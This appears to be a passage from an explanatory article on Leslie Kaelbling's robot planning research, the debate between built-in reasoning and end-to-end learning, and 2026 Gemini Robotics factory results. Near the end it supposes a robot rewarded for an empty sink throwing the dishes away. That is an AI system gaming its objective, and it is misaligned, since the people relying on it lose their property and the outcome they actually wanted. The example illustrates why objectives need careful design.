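1. The robot makes a short plan in coarse steps, reasoning back from the goal. To put the cup on the shelf, it must be holding the cup, and the space that the arm and cup will pass through must be empty. The box is in that space. The plan is to clear the space, pick up the cup and put it on the shelf.
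2. The robot works out only how to clear the space. It chooses a free spot on the counter for the box, a way to grip it and a path for the arm. It does not yet plan how to reach the cup.
3. It moves the box.
4. It plans how to pick up the cup, starting from the way things now stand. If the box has ended up five centimetres from the intended spot, the robot plans around its real position.

If a step is still too complicated, the robot divides it again, until it reaches a movement its motors can carry out.

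Dividing a task into short plans reduces the search. If a task takes 12 movements and the robot has 10 choices for each, there are 10<sup>12</sup> possible sequences. If the robot can divide the task into three parts of four movements, there are only 3 × 10<sup>4</sup>, plus at most 10<sup>3</sup> for a coarse plan of three steps with 10 choices each. The saving depends on being able to plan the parts separately. The method also keeps exact positions and shapes, so the designer doesn't have to divide the kitchen into a grid beforehand.

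The hierarchy lessens two problems that Kaelbling saw in classical planning in 1988, that it is slow and that a real robot's actions are tiny. The robot reasons mostly about large steps and deals with small movements only when it is about to make them. This was very different from her earlier approach of compiling a complete policy before the robot started, although the designer still had to describe the actions for the planner.

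Acting before the plan is complete is safe if the robot can undo what it does. If it puts the box in front of the cup, blocking the way, it can pick the box up again and loses only time. The method fails if an early step makes the goal impossible to reach. A robot might push the box to the back of the counter, out of reach, and only then discover that the box is blocking the cup. A planner that had worked out all the steps beforehand could have chosen another spot.

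On the podcast, Kaelbling explained her reasons using the example of a trip to New York. A traveller can plan to fly there and find an office building without planning the walk through the airport, since nobody knows in advance which gate the plane will use or who will be in the way. The traveller has to make "a leap of faith" that the details will work out, but needs some basis for it. People can sensibly estimate how long it takes to walk through the airport in Kuala Lumpur even if they have never been there, and a robot needs similar estimates of how hard its subgoals will be. Kaelbling thought the interesting question was how to acquire these estimates. Members of the group have since trained models to predict whether a proposed plan is feasible (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2023).

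She also acknowledged a weak point in reasoning back from the goal. It should leave fewer options to consider than searching forward through everything the robot could do, but she said it has not turned out to be better in research on AI planning. She still believes in it, though she cannot prove it.

*Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now* presents a later version of the method, which Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez used to solve problems in a simulated kitchen that required picking up or putting down an object about 100 times. These are long tasks for a planner that has to account for geometry, but a simulation leaves out many of the ways real cameras and grippers fail.

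Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez extended the method to belief states in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* (2013). The robot's goal can now be to become sufficiently sure that a cup is in a cupboard. Its plan can include looking behind a box as well as moving it, and it plans again when an observation changes its beliefs.

### Plans from a language model, skills from one example

Such a planner needs a designer to describe every kind of action, and people ask for things that no designer has described. The group's PRoC3S system gets its plans from a large language model instead. *Trust the PRoC3S* (2024), by Aidan Curtis, Nishanth Kumar, Jing Cao, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, starts from the fact that a language model can often name sensible steps but is poor at choosing exact positions and angles.

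They therefore have the language model write a short program with the numbers left open. For a request to put fruit on a plate, the program might place each piece at some point within the rim. A second program tries values for the open numbers and tests each version in a simulator. It rejects a version if the arm cannot reach, objects collide or something falls over. If no values work, the language model receives a report of what went wrong and writes a new program.

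The researchers tested PROC3S in three simulated settings, where it solved manipulation tasks more reliably and efficiently than the earlier methods they compared it with. The division of labour is sensible, because an error in the language model's geometry only leads to another round of search. However, the check depends on how accurately the simulator models the room, and it cannot catch a plan that is physically possible but does not do what the user intended.

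PROC3S tests the whole plan before the robot moves, so it can avoid putting the box where it will be in the way later, but it needs the details of the later steps in advance. *TAMPAgent* (November 2026) is a planner closer to the 2011 method. An AI agent writes down the problem and a plan, then uses software tools to check the first action in full, leaving the later ones described in words. To pick up an apple, for instance, the robot first detects it and only then plans the grasp. If no version of the first action passes, the agent tries other objects or viewpoints, then another plan, then new assumptions about the scene. If the tools are correct, the robot will not attempt an infeasible action. It may still follow a poor plan, and a feasible first action can lead to a dead end, as with the box at the back of the counter.

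A planner also needs skills to combine. *One-Shot Manipulation Strategy Learning by Making Contact Analogies* (2025), by Yuyao Liu, Jiayuan Mao, Joshua Tenenbaum, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, presents a method for learning a skill from one demonstration. Someone who has seen a cane pull a distant object closer can do the same with an umbrella, because its curved handle can also hook the object. The method looks for such correspondences in two stages. It first compares overall shapes, using features from a neural network that others had trained, to find roughly where the new object should make contact. It then compares the local curvature of the surfaces to choose the exact points.

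They tested the method on three tasks: scooping, hanging and hooking objects. It ran faster than existing methods and worked better on new categories of object. The gain comes partly from the researchers' assumption that the places where objects touch matter more than the rest of their shape. That holds for a hook, but a similar curve does not guarantee that a tool is strong or stiff enough for the job.

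The group has also studied what a robot should practise. With an algorithm called Estimate, Extrapolate, and Situate, a robot such as the four-legged Spot assesses how well it performs each skill and predicts how much practice would improve it. Its planner then helps it decide which skills to practise, favouring those most useful for its tasks. Kaelbling had wanted robots to correct their own programs through experience since her time at Teleos.

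### Present posts

As of 2026, Kaelbling still holds the Panasonic professorship and is also director of research at the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence. In 2021 she and Tenenbaum were among its scientific advisors. The Quest brings together researchers who study intelligence in people, animals and machines. Kaelbling told the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences that they hope to find the principles that underlie brains, behaviour and what engineers can build by studying them together.

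## Her current position: robots that reason with what they have learned

Since 2024 Kaelbling has given several versions of a talk about whether robots should still reason while they act. She describes classical AI systems as "rational at run-time", meaning that they stored explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and drew inferences from them to choose each action. In the abstract for a November 2024 lecture in Maryland, she wrote that the success of neural networks was evidence that this approach "may no longer have a role to play in AI", and proposed to examine the question.

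Its main rival is end-to-end learning, which trains one network to map sensor input directly to motor commands, with little built-in structure. In *The Role of Rationality in Modern AI* (2025), a version of her talk for an audience in Singapore, she credited end-to-end methods with "great success in a wide variety of domains". In her abstract for an April 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon, *The Role of Rationality in Modern Robotics*, she repeats this praise but adds that the limits of this kind of learning have begun to show, and that many practitioners are putting search and explicit reasoning back into their systems.

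### What to build in

Kaelbling divides the making of a robot between "the factory", where engineers design it, and "the wild", where a customer uses it, terms she used in a 2020 talk, *Doing for robots what nature did for us*. In May 2026 she said in *The role of rationality in modern robotics* (Sciascia, 2026) that engineers should build in whatever holds throughout our world, and that the robot should learn the detailed models and policies, particularly for sensing and movement, both before and after delivery.

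Her standard example of good built-in structure is convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A network that has learned to detect the rim of a cup on the left of a picture can detect it on the right without further examples. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, she said the field should look for more ideas like this, and suggested forward search, abstraction and the notion that objects exist. Similarly, she told Woods, "Gravity points down, matter tends to clump together". A robot that only has to work in this world can rely on such regularities, which make its problem much easier than the general one.

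There is also a mathematical reason. Kaelbling argues that the only way to learn from less data is to narrow the set of possible answers beforehand. Her thesis did this with *k*-DNF rules, and they show how large the effect can be. A standard result in learning theory says that a rule that fits *m* random examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

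*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of rules the learner may choose from. With thirty yes-or-no sensors there are 2<sup>30</sup> situations, and a completely free choice of rule needs more than 7 billion examples to guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. Rules that combine at most two facts at a time draw on only 1,800 conditions, and about 12,500 examples are enough. The price is that if no rule in the smaller set is any good, more data will not help.

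### A world model and a planner make a policy

When Sciascia asked which tasks should go to learning and which to reasoning, Kaelbling objected to the contrast, because a robot can reason with models it has learned. She said that today's search techniques are largely the classical ones, but the models they search now come from data or from large language models.

She had made a related point on the podcast, that a robot's learned world model and a planner together form a policy. This policy differs from a table or a network only in how it stores and computes the answer, which she calls a trade-off between time and space.

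Suppose ten objects in a kitchen can each be in any of 20 places. There are about ten trillion possible arrangements, so a table with an action for each would be far too large to store. The robot would also need a new table for every goal. A world model needs only some rules for what happens when the robot moves an object, but the robot then has to search for a plan. A neural network is in between, since it can treat similar arrangements alike without storing each one. Kaelbling would expect riding a unicycle, which leaves no time to search, to need a different representation than algebra.

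She therefore wants robots to "compile" their reasoning into fast policies for routine situations and reason at run time only in unusual ones. In her Gapps work, a compiler produced the whole policy before the robot moved. Now she would train small models to predict the planner's answer in common cases. She would also use learned shortcuts for the search and break large problems into smaller ones. A robot that makes breakfast every day could follow a stored policy and start planning only when the milk runs out.

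The robot also has to decide when to stop and think. In Kaelbling's example, a robot has decided to make a certain sandwich and is looking for bread. Should it reconsider its choice if the bread is stale, if there isn't any, or if somebody has left a tastier lunch in the fridge? It cannot reconsider everything all the time. In another example, a robot finds an apple out of reach and has to look for "another apple", a phrase that is hard to define formally. She offered these as problems to work on and gave no rule for solving them. They are a drawback of her design, because a robot that reasons only sometimes needs a way to tell when reasoning is worth the time.

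Kaelbling thinks a robot in a completely new situation can often assemble a solution from parts it already knows. If it lacks too many of those parts, it should represent its own uncertainty, as in her work on belief states, so that it can act cautiously or look for more information.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Richard Sutton, one of the editors who had resigned from *Machine Learning* with her, wrote the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he observed that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and general methods that use ever cheaper computation overtake these systems. He found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

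This is a serious challenge to Kaelbling, whose career includes several systems that depended on a designer's rules. But Sutton's two general methods are learning and search, so he does not object to a planner as such. He also accepted that modern vision networks use convolution. He and Kaelbling disagree about how much more to build in. Sutton said researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about space and objects, among other things, whereas Kaelbling considers the notion of an object one of the most important things to give a robot.

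Kaelbling admitted on the podcast that the case for one giant network is "hard to argue with" except for the amount of data it needs. Training such a network by trial and error would also break many robots. She thought neither extreme would work, whether a program written from introspection or "a giant bunch of neural goo".

Since then, two developments have weakened the objection about data. Developers can replace some physical trials with simulated ones, in which no robot breaks. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real situations and to analyse failures. Training on one robot can also help with another. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released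 in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. If data becomes easy enough to obtain, a large network's need for more of it matters much less, and the designer's time becomes the greater constraint.

### What the robots did in 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's next robot model on 10 November. The model is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and instructions in words and outputs movements. Google DeepMind tested it on Apollo 2 humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked up loose metal brackets and put them into trays in the order the production line required, succeeding 96% of the time.

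This was a proof of concept on working production lines, a harder setting than a laboratory. But Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how long the test lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help. If the 96% applies to each part and the failures are independent, a robot that never corrected a mistake would fill a tray of 20 parts perfectly 44% of the time.

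Household tasks had gone less well in July. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own success rates for the earlier model:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
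| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over previous models in tests on more than 200 tasks. If these gains are relative and the tests included the dustpan task, its success rate would now be between 42% and 64%.

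In November 2025 Kaelbling warned companies not to believe every video they see. She told Woods that what researchers build works 30% of the time, "and that's on a good day". The figure was a quip about research robots in general, not a measurement. A year later, the success rate in the Mercedes test is far higher than 30%, and even the worst of the July figures is slightly higher. Her warning still made sense that July for anyone who wanted a robot to take out the rubbish.

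Each Gemini robot relies on more than one network. At Mercedes, one model tracked the workflow while another controlled the hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier version of this division, in which the first model plans the task, estimates its own progress, looks up information if necessary and gives the second model each step as an instruction in ordinary language. The second model turns the instruction into movement.

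Checking progress is very important in long tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system can automate chores with hundreds of steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time and never checks its work would complete a 100-step chore less than 2% of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry the step once, it would complete the chore about 85% of the time.

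The design supports Kaelbling's claim that developers are returning to explicit reasoning at run time. It is much weaker evidence for her view of what engineers should build in, because Google's planner is a large trained network that writes its plans in words, whereas her group's planners usually search a world model whose parts an engineer has defined.

### The cost of each new ability

Kaelbling gave Sciascia a test for when learning from data alone is failing. If every new ability or setting needs about as much extra data as the last one did, the robot is not really generalising. For example, if each new task takes 1,000 demonstrations, a hundred tasks take 100,000. If the first task takes 1,000 but each later one takes 10% fewer than the one before, a hundred tasks take just under 10,000, and further tasks require almost none.

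This is the right test for the dispute, because a success rate alone can't settle it. A company could reach 96% on brackets by collecting an enormous number of bracket examples, and would then have to start again with door handles. The best evidence against Kaelbling is that Gemini Robotics 2 needs only a few hours to adapt to a new body, which suggests that much of what the model learned on other robots carries over. The light bulb results support her side. The same hands unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing in is harder, since the robot has to line up the thread, but the gap shows that a robot can be good at one task without being good at a very similar one. None of the published success rates is accompanied by the amount of data used to reach it.

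The factory test also provides little evidence of how a robot would perform in unfamiliar places. Woods illustrates Kaelbling's goal with a person who walks into a stranger's house anywhere in the world and tries to make tea without asking questions. They have to guess how the kitchen is organised, tell tea from spices, and work out whether to use an electric kettle or a gas stove. Most people would eventually manage, though the tea might not be very good. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises a model that uses reasoning to complete "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks", but sorting known brackets into trays does not test that ability.

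A better experiment would use a series of homes and tasks that the developers had not seen, and record how much extra data the robot needed in each to reach a fixed success rate, say 90%, including simulated data and help from people. If that amount kept falling for a network with little built-in structure, Kaelbling's main objection would fail. If it stayed level for that network but fell for a robot with her kind of structure, she would be right. The comparison would also have to count engineers' hours, since a planner may need little data only because engineers spent months describing actions for it.

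Kaelbling may not be the person to organise this. On the podcast she said that time spent arguing about tests of intelligence would be better spent "just making the robots work better". She also said that she finds contests demotivating, though she acknowledged that they sometimes produce good ideas.

### Objectives, jobs and forecasts

Her public remarks on the risks of AI are few and mostly practical. She told the podcast about some military ethicists who wanted to discuss autonomous weapons. They first asked whether her robot had ever done something she didn't expect, and she burst out laughing. She explained that engineers choose a set of possible solutions and an objective, then run a method that searches the set for a good one, without knowing which one will come out. The ethicists had imagined that programmers tell a robot to go forward a metre, turn left and take a picture.

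Engineers therefore need to choose the objective carefully. A robot rewarded for an empty sink, for instance, might throw the dishes away. Kaelbling said that anyone who has worked on optimisation has found the best solution and then realised that the objective was wrong. She expected engineers to spend less time designing algorithms and more time designing objectives, which means asking what they want and what their optimiser is likely to do with it. She said that people do not have to be "freaked out by the robot apocalypse" to accept the importance of value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives compatible with ours.

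She said the question of jobs mattered, but she did not understand sociology or economics well enough to know how to think about it. She also refused to predict when AI would reach human level. She sees the gap between robots and people as only technical, but in 2019 she thought the field was missing ideas, and nobody can say how long it will take to find them.

Sciascia asked her in 2026 whether explicit beliefs and goals were the key to making robots safer and easier to explain. "I don't know if it's 'the key', but it could certainly be helpful", she replied. People can follow what happens inside a robot with this structure and check what its parts mean. If the robot assigns a 95% probability to the stove being off, an engineer can check the stove. This is harder when the robot has learned its own model, because a variable labelled "stove off" may track something else, such as whether the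 kitchen light is on. The robot's goal may also be wrong even if everybody can read it.
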